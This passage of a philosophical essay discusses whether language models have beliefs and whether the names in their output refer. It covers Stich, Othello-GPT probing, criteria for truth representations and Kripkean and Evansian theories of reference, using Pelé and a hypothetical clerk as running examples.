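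Stich's version seems to avoid this problem, because people can have similar networks without having identical ones. But it is hard to say how to measure the similarity. To find out whether Fido's beliefs about bones are like ours, we would have to match his beliefs with ours, and it seems we can do that only if we already know what he believes. With another person, we can start from sentences we both accept. Fido accepts no sentences, so we can only compare causal patterns, meaning which states lead to which others and what they make him do, and in those he is fairly similar to us. The claim that his network is very different from ours is plausible, but it relies on an informal sense of what a dog could know.

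### The dog and the language model

Neither of Stich's works discusses language models, so what his argument implies about them has to be inferred. Comparing them with Fido is useful because the two cases are nearly opposite. We can't find sentences for what Fido believes, though his organisation resembles ours. A language model readily produces such sentences, but we are unsure whether anything in it works like a belief.

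A current chatbot can produce sentences stating that bones support the body, that the middle ear contains three very small ones and that a plastic imitation isn't a bone. It therefore passes the test that made us doubt whether Fido had the concept of a bone. If its sentences about bones express beliefs, we can report those beliefs in our own words, because its other sentences about bones closely match ours.

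But a textbook of anatomy contains the same sentences and doesn't believe anything. Stich requires us to share a network of *beliefs* with a subject, and sentences are evidence of such a network only if the system has states with the right functional role. Roskies notes that Davidson seems to have regarded language as both necessary and sufficient for belief. For Davidson, however, having a language includes being able to express one's thoughts, so we can't call the model's output language in his sense, and conclude that it has beliefs, without assuming that it has thoughts.

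Fido perceives things, wants things and acts on what he has learned. It is less clear whether a language model has anything like desires, or whether one stored state underlies its answers to many different questions about bones. Stich recalls that he, William Ramsey and Joseph Garon raised a doubt about some systems of this general type in 1990, when they argued that certain neural-network models of memory are incompatible with our everyday conception of belief.

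If the two cases are opposite, Armstrong's proposal helps much less with a language model than with a dog. In a transparent report, we leave open *how* a believer thinks of something, but we still attribute a belief. If we doubt that a model has beliefs at all, saying that it believes of Edson Arantes do Nascimento that he was a footballer is no safer than saying that it believes that Pelé was a footballer.

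If a model does have beliefs, Stich's objections to Armstrong don't prevent us from reporting them transparently. "The model believes Edson Arantes do Nascimento to have been a footballer" requires some true opaque report, and "the model believes that Pelé was a footballer" is an obvious candidate. We only have to exchange two names for the same man, which Stich accepted in 1979 that the transparent reading allows. We don't need a substitute for "footballer", because the model's use of that word is close to ours.

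On Stich's later account, whether such a report is true depends on why someone makes it. If a user wants to know how the system will answer further questions about Pelé, it matters most whether the system connects the same information with his name as we do, and the report may be true. If someone is deciding whether to let the system handle Pelé's contracts, it matters more whether the information will affect what the system does, and the same report may be false. But Stich takes some resemblance in causal pattern for granted, so a system whose states had none would not believe anything about Pelé in either conversation.

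Mrs T's buttons suggest a way to test for that resemblance. We could give the system a task that depends on what Pelé did for a living without asking it directly, such as sorting letters into one folder for footballers and another for everyone else. If it files Pelé's letters correctly, reconsiders when it finds evidence that one of them came from another man, and uses the same information in different kinds of tasks, then the information has something like the role of a belief. If the system answered the direct question correctly but misfiled the letters, the information would lack part of that role.

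A good result still wouldn't satisfy everyone. John Haugeland argued that computer programs don't really understand the stories they answer questions about, because they have no concern for who they are as lasting individuals. Stich thinks Haugeland makes this conclusion tempting by concentrating on situations involving guilt, embarrassment or threats to self-image, where the difference between a computer and a person is especially important. We might agree that a system doesn't really understand a story of public disgrace and still say that it believes Pelé was a footballer.

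The match between a model's sentences and ours also varies from name to name. A model may produce much of what we would say about "Pelé" but very little of it about "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". Stich's account can allow for this because he compares networks one concept at a time. The model's state would be similar to the one behind our use of the short name but not to the one behind our use of the full name. A belief report with the full name could still be true when only the man matters, as it was for Tom and Eisenhower, but false when someone is about to ask the model a question using that name.

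We couldn't tell which man a model's states concern even from a complete account of how those states affect one another. Stich takes an example from Fodor, in which one program simulates a chess game and another simulates the Six Day War of 1967. By an unlikely accident, the two compile to the same machine code, so a computer goes through the same steps whichever one it runs. Those steps don't determine whether a given symbol stands for a knight or a tank division. Stich says that to find out, we have to look at how the system connects with the world, including the history of its concepts and how the people around it use their words.

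## Whether the states of a language model are beliefs

No theory of belief is generally accepted, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes, and attributing beliefs to AI systems remains controversial. There are three main theories. Representationalists look for an inner state with the right content and effects. Dispositionalists ask what a system would do in various circumstances, and interpretationists ask whether attributing beliefs to it makes good sense of its behaviour.

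Dispositionalists and representationalists can disagree about whether a system has a belief. Suppose a system always acts as though Pelé was a footballer, but uses a separate mechanism for each task. A dispositionalist could say that it believes he was a footballer, while a representationalist would find no single state to call the belief.

### Inner states that represent the world

According to representationalists, to believe that Pelé was a footballer is to have an inner state that has this content and functions as a belief. Jerry Fodor set three conditions for such states: they must be able to be true or false, they must have causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology, such as those that explain why a thirsty man goes to the refrigerator, must be largely true of them.

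In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that language agents meet these conditions. A language agent is a program that surrounds a language model with files of observations, goals and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, the program records each agent's observations as English sentences, and the model selects the important ones and uses them to plan the agent's day. One agent, whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there. The sentences in the file are true or false, and they affect what the agent does much as beliefs and desires would.

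This conclusion applies to the whole agent. A sentence in a file has no effect until the model reads it and responds appropriately, so we still need to know whether anything in the model itself represents the world.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that a language model's activations represent the world. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation: internal states must carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. Much of their evidence comes from Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues trained this model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. They then trained a probe, a separate and simpler program that receives only the model's activations, to classify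 each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, and it was wrong 1.7% of the time.

The probe's success alone doesn't show that the model represents the board, because a powerful probe might recover the moves from the activations and compute the position itself. So the researchers also edited the activations to change a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

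The evidence about reasoning is more mixed. Given a few examples matching shades of red with numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could match shades of blue with their codes. But some models that handle "A is B" fail with "B is A", an inference that should be trivial for anything that believes "A is B".

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, explains why a state can carry information about something without representing it. A printed map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and the ink at the factory, but a traveller uses only the information about the streets. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents something if it carries information that the system can use to respond reliably to that thing in varied conditions, and if the state is part of the mechanism that produces those responses. The states that track Othello squares seem to meet these conditions.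 Yetman leaves open whether any such representation is a belief.

### Truth as the standard for belief

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish belief from other representations by its standard of correctness. A waiter who imagines that he is the head chef of a French restaurant isn't making a mistake just because it is false. But if he believes it, his belief is defective, even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen.

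Pre-training only teaches a model to predict text, so it doesn't seem to hold the model's states to a standard of truth. If much of the training text came from novels in which Pelé was a goalkeeper, a state that represented him as a goalkeeper would help the model predict the text. It would serve the purpose of pre-training despite being false. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with no other training generally lacks beliefs, however detailed its representation of the world.

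They think a model might acquire beliefs if human raters reward it for truthful answers, if a camera connects it with its surroundings, or if developers select its training text for truth. They admit that raters reward answers that seem true to them, which may not be close enough to rewarding true answers.

On this view, a base model and a chatbot made from it could store the same information about Pelé, but only the chatbot would believe it. A comparison with evolution suggests that the distinction may not be so sharp.

 

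Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that humans track the truth in many areas as a by-product. If truth can be the standard for human states because they usually helped by being true, then there seems to be a similar case for applying that standard to a state that helps a base model predict "footballer" by representing Pelé's profession correctly. Hofweber and colleagues would need to explain why a history of selection gives this standard to our states but not to the model's.

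### Dispositions and interpretation

In Robert Stalnaker's version of dispositionalism, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. This definition does not mention conscious experience. Eric Schwitzgebel's version also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, so for him a system that behaved and reasoned like a believer but felt nothing would be a borderline case.

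Stalnaker's definition makes belief depend on desire, which is a problem for attributing beliefs to a bare language model. Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find the model's behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive. The planner of the Valentine's Day party is an easier case, because its efforts over a day make little sense unless it wanted the party to happen.

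Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them to it makes its behaviour suitably intelligible as rational. To avoid attributing beliefs to thermometers, Dennett requires that this interpretation explain the system better than treating it as a mere physical object or artefact does.

Smolin and Wilder's test bears directly on this theory because it infers a model's degree of belief from its probability estimates to predict its decisions, and from its decisions to predict its estimates. Besides kidney disease, the cases concerned the results of social science experiments and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. Some requests presented the same decision as a bet, as a choice between harmful errors, or as a rule to act above a certain probability. Weaker models often needed to be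 more confident before betting, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest model.

For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate for framings and subjects that the researchers had left out when fitting their statistical model. This would be hard to explain by a separate habit for each wording. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. An interpretationist could not easily do so, at least for decisions of the kind they tested.

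Hofweber and colleagues propose a simpler measure of how strongly a model believes a proposition *p*. Ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways it might assent, then do the same for dissent:

strength of belief in *p* = assent / (assent + dissent)

If a model gives a total probability of 0.6 to answers that assent to the question about Pelé, 0.2 to answers that dissent and 0.2 to evasive answers, the measure leaves out the evasive answers and puts its strength of belief at 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. This assumes that the model has beliefs and that its answers reveal them, so the measure would fail for a model that could lie.

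### Four tests for a single sentence

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will reveal a model's beliefs. We can offer people bets to find out what they consider likely, but a model can't collect winnings. They propose looking inside the network for a representation of truth that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to produce its text. The more fully a representation meets their four criteria of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Researchers could apply these criteria to the sentence "Pelé was a footballer" as follows.

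For *accuracy*, they would record the model's activations as it read many sentences already known to be true or false, and train a probe to tell the two apart. They would then check whether the probe classified the sentence about Pelé as true. One success could be luck, so they would need a good score on many sentences that the model ought to get right. Even a good score can mislead. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that only coincided with truth in the original sentences.

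*Coherence* requires the probe to classify "Pelé was not a footballer" as false and "Pelé was a footballer and Paris is in France" as true, and to give the same result for any rewording that keeps a sentence's meaning. It is unclear whether "Edson Arantes do Nascimento was a footballer" is such a rewording of "Pelé was a footballer". A naive Russellian holds that it is, so classifying the two sentences differently would be incoherent, but a Fregean could accept the difference as coherent. Researchers therefore have to take a position on modes of presentation before they can interpret a difference in results between the two names.

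To test *uniformity*, researchers could train a probe only on sentences about cities and numbers, then apply it to sentences about Pelé. If the probe still worked, the model would seem to represent truth in the same way across subjects. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements about cities differed along one direction in a model's activations when the statements were affirmative, and along another when they were negated. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity. They also say that the criterion is partly practical, since a model might track the truth in a piecemeal way that we would find hard to read.

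*Use* concerns what the model does with the representation. Researchers could shift the activations for "Pelé was a footballer" towards falsity, then set the model the letter-sorting task. If it now misfiled Pelé's letters, the representation would be guiding its behaviour as a belief should. If the change affected only its answer to "Is this sentence true?", they might just have found what controls its use of the word "true". The test is harder to apply when we don't know what a system is trying to do, because accurate beliefs are as useful for lying as for speaking honestly.

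Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any representation in a language model meets all four criteria.

### One set of weights for many facts

Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, restates the argument about neural networks that he, Ramsey and Garon gave in 1990. They held that we ordinarily take beliefs to meet three conditions:

- Beliefs are functionally discrete, so one can be at work while another is idle.
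- They are semantically interpretable, which means that we can say what each is about and when it is true.
- They play a causal role in producing other beliefs and desires, and eventually behaviour.

Together, these conditions imply that we can usually ask whether a particular belief contributed to a particular inference, and expect a definite answer. Suppose the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, he may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

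The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. If a system has beliefs in the ordinary sense, there is usually a fact about which of them produced a given conclusion.
2. If a network stores all its propositions across the same weights, there is no such fact.
3. Therefore, a network of this kind has no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

The philosopher Andy Clark rejected step 2. He proposed that a belief causes an action if the agent wouldn't have performed the action without it. If I see a car crash and telephone for help, my belief about the crash is a cause, because without it I wouldn't have called. My belief that cats have fur is not, because I would have called anyway. We can apply this test without finding a separate part of the network for each belief. (Clark also thought that a true believer must grasp the relevant concepts and have a conscious mental life, so passing the test would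 not be sufficient.)

Stich replied that Clark's test fails when a believer has another reason for the same conclusion but doesn't use it. Suppose Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test would then imply that the belief about the train wasn't a cause, although it was. Stich considered such cases common.

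A language model also stores a great many facts in one set of weights, but they may still act separately. When the model processes a text, researchers can sometimes change one pattern of activation by itself, even if it is spread over many units. In Othello-GPT, they changed the model's representation of a single square. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Meng and colleagues, who used interventions to trace factual associations through a model, and Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units that track places and times.

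Such interventions suggest an answer to Stich's objection. If a model drew Clouseau's conclusion, researchers could remove the information about the train while holding the information about the hotel as it was in the original run. If the conclusion disappeared, it had depended on the information about the train, even if the model would otherwise have compensated by using the information about the hotel. But this test requires finding a separate state for each fact. The work on factual associations shows which components matter when a model recalls a fact, but those components may serve many other facts too. So shared weights don't rule out separate beliefs, and whether a model has them may vary from one fact to another.

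Stich himself later doubted that the argument could show that beliefs don't exist. People can be badly wrong about something and still be talking about it. If a network's states lacked one of the three conditions, we might conclude either that it had no beliefs or that we had been mistaken about what beliefs are like. Stich suspected that nothing settles which we should conclude.

### Doubts about behaviour and reasoning

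Shanahan's sceptical case is about how we use words, and he doesn't claim to have discovered that models lack some inner essence of belief. He thinks it is reasonable to say that a bare network encodes knowledge, but misleading to say that something completely passive has beliefs. Even for a chatbot, he thinks "it thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of" is a natural but loose way to talk, because a simple chatbot can't go and look to see whether something is true. But this objection can't require a believer to check each belief in person, since most people who believe that Pelé was a footballer never saw him play.

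Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue for a stronger conclusion, that language models don't think at all:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. Therefore, language models do not think.

They call a thinker "rational" if its premises support its conclusions in most cases. They defend step 1 by saying that if something *never* responded correctly to its evidence, we should deny that it was a thinker instead of calling it an extremely irrational one. They defend step 2 by arguing that a model's premises would always be about patterns of words, and such premises don't support conclusions about the world.

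Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reject step 1. They argue that a bad inference is still an inference, and that making inferences is a kind of thinking. A mathematics teacher who marks a student's inference as wrong doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. So if models were irrational in Stoljar and Zhang's sense, they would be thinkers.

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that language models are neither rational nor irrational, because their thinking, if they have any, consists only of associations. Someone who got sick after eating fish may feel nauseous at its smell, even after learning that poison was to blame. Reasons don't remove this association, but it can weaken through extinction, in which the smell repeatedly occurs without the sickness, or through counterconditioning, in which the smell is paired with something pleasant. Gottlieb and colleagues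 classify a transition between thoughts as associative if these are the only ways to change it directly.

They then compare these processes with the ways people change models. A model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will lose the habit if further training repeatedly presents "sleep" without "furiously", which they regard as extinction. They consider it counterconditioning when raters give rude answers low scores. Changing the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words doesn't count, because it doesn't target any particular transition.

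Talking to a model is the hardest case for those who deny that its states are beliefs, though they also deny that talking to it is rational intervention. Suppose a user mentions once that Pelé's full name was Edson Arantes do Nascimento, and the system then applies what it has stored about Pelé to a contract that uses the full name. If it would withdraw the conclusion on learning that the contract belonged to a namesake, its response looks more like revising a belief in light of evidence than like the extinction of a conditioned response, which takes repetition. A single success might still come from a learned pattern of conversation, so we would want to vary the evidence and check whether the system's conclusions changed with it.

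The dispute matters for belief because, as Gottlieb and colleagues assume, associating two things differs from thinking that one is true of the other. A person can associate lawyers with dishonesty without believing that lawyers are dishonest. Likewise, a link between "Pelé" and "footballer" would not by itself be a belief that Pelé was a footballer. A purely associative thinker could have beliefs, but only if some of the states that its associations connected had complete contents.

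### The network, the conversation and the character

Suppose a network has learned that Pelé was a footballer but doesn't connect him with his full name. In one conversation, a user supplies the full name and then asks the system to play a film critic who insists that Pelé was only ever an actor. The network, the system running in this conversation, and the critic now seem to have different beliefs.

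The network has stored the information about football, so that information is available in every conversation. But the network doesn't act until someone runs it, and the representations that Goldstein and Levinstein describe are in the activations, which exist only during a run. We can say that the network believes Pelé was a footballer, roughly as we attribute standing beliefs to a sleeping person. It doesn't believe that Nascimento was Pelé, since only this conversation links the names.

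The running instance, meaning the network together with the text of one conversation, can combine the stored information with what the user said, draw conclusions, and revise them. Smolin and Wilder measured how far instances of one network can diverge. They had two models reason about a case five separate times, then asked for several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the estimates for a single case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers from one instance helped predict the decisions of another, but they were generally better at predicting that same instance's decisions.

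The critic's statements are poor evidence of what either of them believes. If the user interrupts the game to ask for help with Pelé's contracts, and the system immediately treats him as a footballer, the instance has kept the information while the character denied it. Hofweber and colleagues' standard supports the same conclusion, because a false line can be right for the part. If the system instead went on treating Pelé as an actor whatever the user asked, we would have reason to say that the instance itself had changed its belief.

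The running instance is the best default candidate for the believer, because it has the representations, it acts, and what it learns in the conversation can change what it does next. When all or nearly all instances would start with the same belief, we can attribute that belief to the network as a convenient generalisation. In a language agent, files carry information from one run to the next, so the believer is better understood as the larger system that includes them. Two agents using the same network could disagree about who Nascimento was because only one had a note of it.

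## What ties a model's words or states to one particular object

For a model's belief to be about Pelé, something has to connect the belief with him and not just with whoever fits a description. Philosophers have proposed several such connections for human beliefs. Some don't require the thinker to have encountered the object, which matters because a model trained on text has never encountered anyone.

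### How people think about particular things

Kripke rejected the theory that names refer by description, partly because speakers can have false information about the bearer of a name. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, illustrates this with Martha, who has spent years with an isolated community and has never heard of Barack Obama. A conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. Martha can now ask who Obama is and whether he is still alive, and her questions are about Obama even though the only thing she has heard about him is false.

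Kripke proposed instead that a chain of communication links a name to its bearer. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it spreads from speaker to speaker. Someone at the far end of the chain can refer to the person named without being able to describe him. Kripke added that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference. If I hear "Napoleon" and give the name to my pet aardvark, my use of it isn't part of the chain that leads back to the emperor.

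Gareth Evans agreed that causes matter, but he focused on the source of a speaker's information. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) retells his story of a youth nicknamed "Turnip" who leaves his village. Years later a stranger settles there, and the older villagers take him for Turnip. At first, most of what they associate with the name comes from the youth. As they get to know the stranger, he becomes the dominant source of their information, and Evans thought that "Turnip" would then refer to him. Kripke's chain would still lead to the youth, since nobody decided to use the name differently.

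Perception provides a more direct connection. In "Belief De Re" (1977), Tyler Burge gives the example of seeing a man approach through swirling fog. We can believe of him that he is wearing a red cap, although we couldn't describe him well enough to distinguish him from everyone else. The belief is about him because we are seeing him, not because he fits our description. Burge also argues that a creature without any beliefs of this kind would have no beliefs at all. If he is right, a model that can't have beliefs about particular objects can't have general ones either.

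### A famous footballer and an unknown clerk

These theories make different predictions about a language model, especially for people who rarely appear in its training text. Pelé appears there often, but a hypothetical clerk in Santos, Rosa Teixeira, appears only once, in a local newspaper article about her winning a raffle in 1962. The reporter was mistaken, and one of Teixeira's colleagues won it.

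| Proposed tie | Pelé | Rosa Teixeira |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a description | Yes. The model associates his name with facts that are true only of him, such as winning three World Cups as a player. | No. "The clerk who won the raffle" fits her colleague. |
| Perception | No | No |
| A chain of uses of the name | Yes, if training can continue a chain | Yes, on the same condition, if the article had a lasting effect on the model |
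| The dominant source of information | Pelé | Rosa, if what the model associates with her name comes mainly from the article |

The condition about a lasting effect may not be met, because a single article among trillions of words may leave no trace. A model trained on the article may still say that Rosa Teixeira was a clerk, because that is a plausible thing to say about a woman in an old local newspaper. The answer would be correct, but nothing about her would have caused it. Researchers could check this with a small model by retraining it without the article, since an unchanged answer would show that the article wasn't its source.

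### Whether training continues the chain

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller doubt that a system can learn meaning from text alone. They imagine a superintelligent octopus that learns English by listening in on people who live on land. It learns to use "coconut" exactly as they do, but it has never been on land and can't connect the word with coconuts. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't know what the word means, and that a model trained only on text doesn't either.

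Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that a model's training text consists of words with a history of being used to refer to things, not just bare shapes. We can refer to Shakespeare without having met him because we belong to a community whose use of his name goes back to the poet. In their view, a model's ability to do the same depends on whether it belongs to our speech community. They leave open whether membership requires certain intentions.

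Koch argues that it doesn't. Martha's intention, when she first picks up Obama's name, can't be to refer to a person she already has in mind, because she has no idea who he is. She only needs to intend to use the name for whoever the other speaker was talking about. Afterwards she can use it automatically, as people usually do. The name keeps its reference unless she decides to use it differently. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

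1. The names in the training text refer, because the people who wrote it belong to chains that lead back to the bearers of those names.
2. To join a chain, a new user needs something that makes its later uses of a name continue the earlier ones.
3. In people, an intention does this. In a language model, training does it, because developers build the model to use words as the text uses them.
4. After that, a name keeps its reference unless the user intends to change it, and a system without intentions can't do so.
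5. Therefore, the names in the model's output refer to what they refer to in the training text.

Koch's argument doesn't rely on mental states, which Koch assumes models lack. It extends to words such as "gold" and "tiger", which Kripke thought spread through a community in the same way as names. It also covers names first introduced to a system in conversation. If a user tells a chat system about Rosa Teixeira, the system can pick up the name from the user, but only for that chat.

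*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a reply to Koch, rejects step 3. It argues that training treats the text only as data about which words tend to follow which, not as sentences in which people referred to things. If somebody counted how often "and" occurs in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer, it wouldn't matter to the count that the two philosophers were expressing thoughts.

The essay also finds no suitable intention behind a model's use of a name. Suppose a father and son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account and use the same bank. When the bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them, although no employee had either man in mind. The general intentions of the bank's programmers and staff, together with the form each Samuel filled in, are enough to settle which one. According to the essay, nothing comparable lies behind ChatGPT's use of a name.

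On this account, the output can still be meaningful. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" can display a truth because its designers built it to do so, and ChatGPT's developers likewise designed it to answer questions with true sentences. On the same account, the model treats a name more or less as a detailed description. That explains how it could say true things about Pelé, but Rosa Teixeira is a harder case because the model's description of her is false.

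The comparison with counting makes training seem less dependent on content than it is. The number of times Kant used "and" doesn't show what he was discussing, whereas a model's continuation of "Pelé was a" depends on what people wrote about Pelé. The essay itself grants that training gives the model an implicit semantics and conception of the world. It also relies partly on ChatGPT's account of how it works, which is weak evidence, although nobody disputes that training adjusts the model to predict tokens.

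Researchers disagree about whether this kind of dependence can pass on reference without an intention. An example in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) suggests that it can. A page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare and lands in a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name on the copy still refers to the poet. If so, nobody needs to intend anything at the moment of copying. But the photocopier has no thoughts about Shakespeare, so such an argument can show that a model's words refer without showing that the model thinks about anything.

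### Names that the training text doesn't contain

Lederman and Mahowald begin by defending the view that language models are "cultural technologies" like libraries or printing presses. On this view, held by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and others, the models pass on what people have said without having beliefs or intentions of their own, so all reference in their output must derive from human reference.

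The view is consistent with models producing new sentences. Suppose a program takes a sentence about Shakespeare's birth and replaces his name with another from its data, producing "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The sentence is false, but it is meaningful because the program takes its words from people and preserves the structure that made the original intelligible. A program that draws single words at random might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by luck. The name would refer to Shakespeare, but Lederman and Mahowald deny that the words would form a sentence, because only chance connects them. They think modern models, unlike the random program, are sensitive enough to what makes text intelligible to produce meaningful sentences.

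New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take this to be Robespierre. Presumably nobody in the training text had called him Marion Starlight, so the name couldn't have inherited its reference from earlier uses. They also describe, but don't test, a task in which the objects would be new as well, where a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then talks about them.

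They consider four groups of people whose intentions might give the new name its reference:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training might supply it. But a model without such training could probably perform the task too.
- The developers might supply it. But another team could build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, and its text would seem equally meaningful.
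- The user who wrote the request might supply it. But a random process could have produced the same request.
- The reader might supply it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, but a reader can also make sense of words that the wind has blown into the sand, and those refer to nothing.

It would be simpler to say that the model *intends* "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, and this would also predict how the model would answer further questions about her. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should count successful naming as evidence that models have beliefs and intentions.

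The single example is less clear than they suggest, because the clues don't fit only Robespierre. Louis de Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died with him. GPT-4 added that Starlight wrote a famous pamphlet on the rights of the third estate, which sounds more like the Abbé Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. The model hadn't written down whom it had chosen, so it may not have settled on anyone. To find out, researchers could save the conversation at that point, continue it many times and ask each time who Starlight was. If the answer was nearly always Robespierre, "Starlight" would have had a definite reference before anyone asked. If the answers varied, the model would have been producing clues that fitted several people.

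Even a consistent answer wouldn't make the reference wholly new, because the model would have got its information about Robespierre from people who used his ordinary name and would only have attached a new label to it. The picture task avoids this problem because no earlier text is about those shapes. Koch allows that a model could in principle introduce a name by giving a description. But training can explain only how a model takes over existing names, not how it introduces new ones, which seems much more likely to require an intention.

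### What connects an internal state with an object

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière start from the model's internal states instead of its words. As Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, explains, they think such a state can be about something in the world without direct sensory contact, but not just because it is related to other words or states. They set two conditions:

- The state must stand in an appropriate causal and informational relation to the thing.
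- A history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

A state that responds to text about Pelé could meet the informational condition indirectly, because Pelé played football, people wrote about it, and the model learned from what they wrote. It is less clear whether training gives the state the right function. Pre-training rewards successful prediction, so the state's function might be to carry information about what people write about Pelé rather than about Pelé himself. Lederman and Mahowald report that Coelho Mollo and Millière, in an earlier version of their paper, relied mainly on later training with human feedback, in which raters impose a standard directed at truth.

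Lederman and Mahowald object that models without this training also seem to produce meaningful text. Both sides could be right, since the word "Pelé" in a base model's output might refer to the footballer the way a photocopied name does, even if no state inside the model has the function of carrying information about him.

Cappelen and Dever apply Evans's idea to an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit. It receives a large body of data about a loan applicant named Lucie and judges her to be a high risk. Her name plays little part in the calculation, so we could interpret the result in two ways:

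- Something that has all the properties in the data is a high risk.
- Lucie is a high risk.

If some of the data are wrong, the general claim may not be about Lucie. Cappelen and Dever prefer to treat the data as a mental file, which is about its dominant source. If most of the important data came from Lucie, the result is about her, even if some came from someone else by mistake.

Pelé's son Edson, known as Edinho, kept goal for Santos. A model might combine information about father and son under the name "Edson Nascimento". On Evans's theory, the model's state is about whichever man is the dominant source of that information, and it contains some misinformation about him.

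Cappelen and Dever think dominance depends partly on which interpretation would give the system's users the most knowledge, and therefore on what the users care about. For instance, a system might start by assessing the American economy and gradually come to base its verdicts on data from California. Whether "the economy is doing well" then refers to the United States or only to California may depend on what its users want to know. Like Evans, Cappelen and Dever do not define dominance by simple counting.

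This seems reasonable for outputs that people use as reports, but odder as a theory of what a system thinks about. If one user cares about the father's career and another about the son's, the model's state might be about both men or neither, though nothing in the model or its history differs. On such a theory, whoever reports the belief helps determine which object it is about, as well as how the report describes that object.

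Rhee thinks that all these accounts rely too much on the idea of a single link between a word and a thing. Someone who uses "Paris" competently can distinguish the French capital from Paris in Texas, accept corrections, draw conclusions and continue a conversation about the city. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a *referential profile*, and argues that such profiles leave traces in language, which training can turn into numerical relations inside a model. The context brings up different profiles for "Paris" in "Paris is the capital of" and "Paris, Texas".

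Profiles help explain how a model applies the right information in the right context, which a chain of names doesn't explain. But a profile alone may not determine which object the model is referring to. If two clerks called Rosa Teixeira had led lives that looked the same in every document, the model's abilities would fit both equally well. To say which one it was referring to, we would still need to know whose documents it had learned from.

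### Words that refer and thoughts about an object

When a model writes "Rosa Teixeira was a clerk", we can ask whether the name refers to Rosa and whether the model has a thought about her. Koch answers only the question about the name, and explicitly sets aside whether models themselves refer to anything when they use one. Rhee likewise defends only a kind of reference that derives from human practice and involves no understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions come closer to thought because they concern states inside the model, but a state can carry information about a person without representing anything as true of them.

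A thought about Pelé must also attribute something to him, such as having been a footballer. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a state does this if its function is to produce judgements that guide action. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Hanks, in which trainers teach wasps to fly towards the smell of TNT. Hanks thinks a wasp classifies an object as smelling of TNT by flying to it. If this standard is right, the requirement isn't very demanding, though a name that refers isn't enough to meet it.

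The argument from new names is the only one of these that leads directly to beliefs and intentions, and it depends on interpretationism and on a success that remains largely untested. There is also a less direct route, which combines evidence about belief with Evans's early theory:

1. The model has a state that works as a belief that someone was a footballer.
2. The information in this state comes mainly from Pelé, by way of what people wrote about him.
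3. A belief is about the main source of the information in it.
4. Therefore, the model has a belief about Pelé.

Behavioural and internal tests could support step 1, and the training text could support step 2. Step 3 is a philosophical claim, and Evans himself later denied that a causal source is enough. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he argued that to think about an object, a thinker must be able to distinguish it from all others. A model could plausibly do this for Pelé but not for Rosa Teixeira. It might then use her name to refer to her without being able to think about her.

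Requiring a distinguishing description seems too strict for people. We would ordinarily say that someone who can't tell Feynman from Gell-Mann still believes Feynman was a physicist. If a model's state plays a similar role, we need some reason other than the lack of a distinguishing description to deny that the model has such a belief.

### Images, cameras and search

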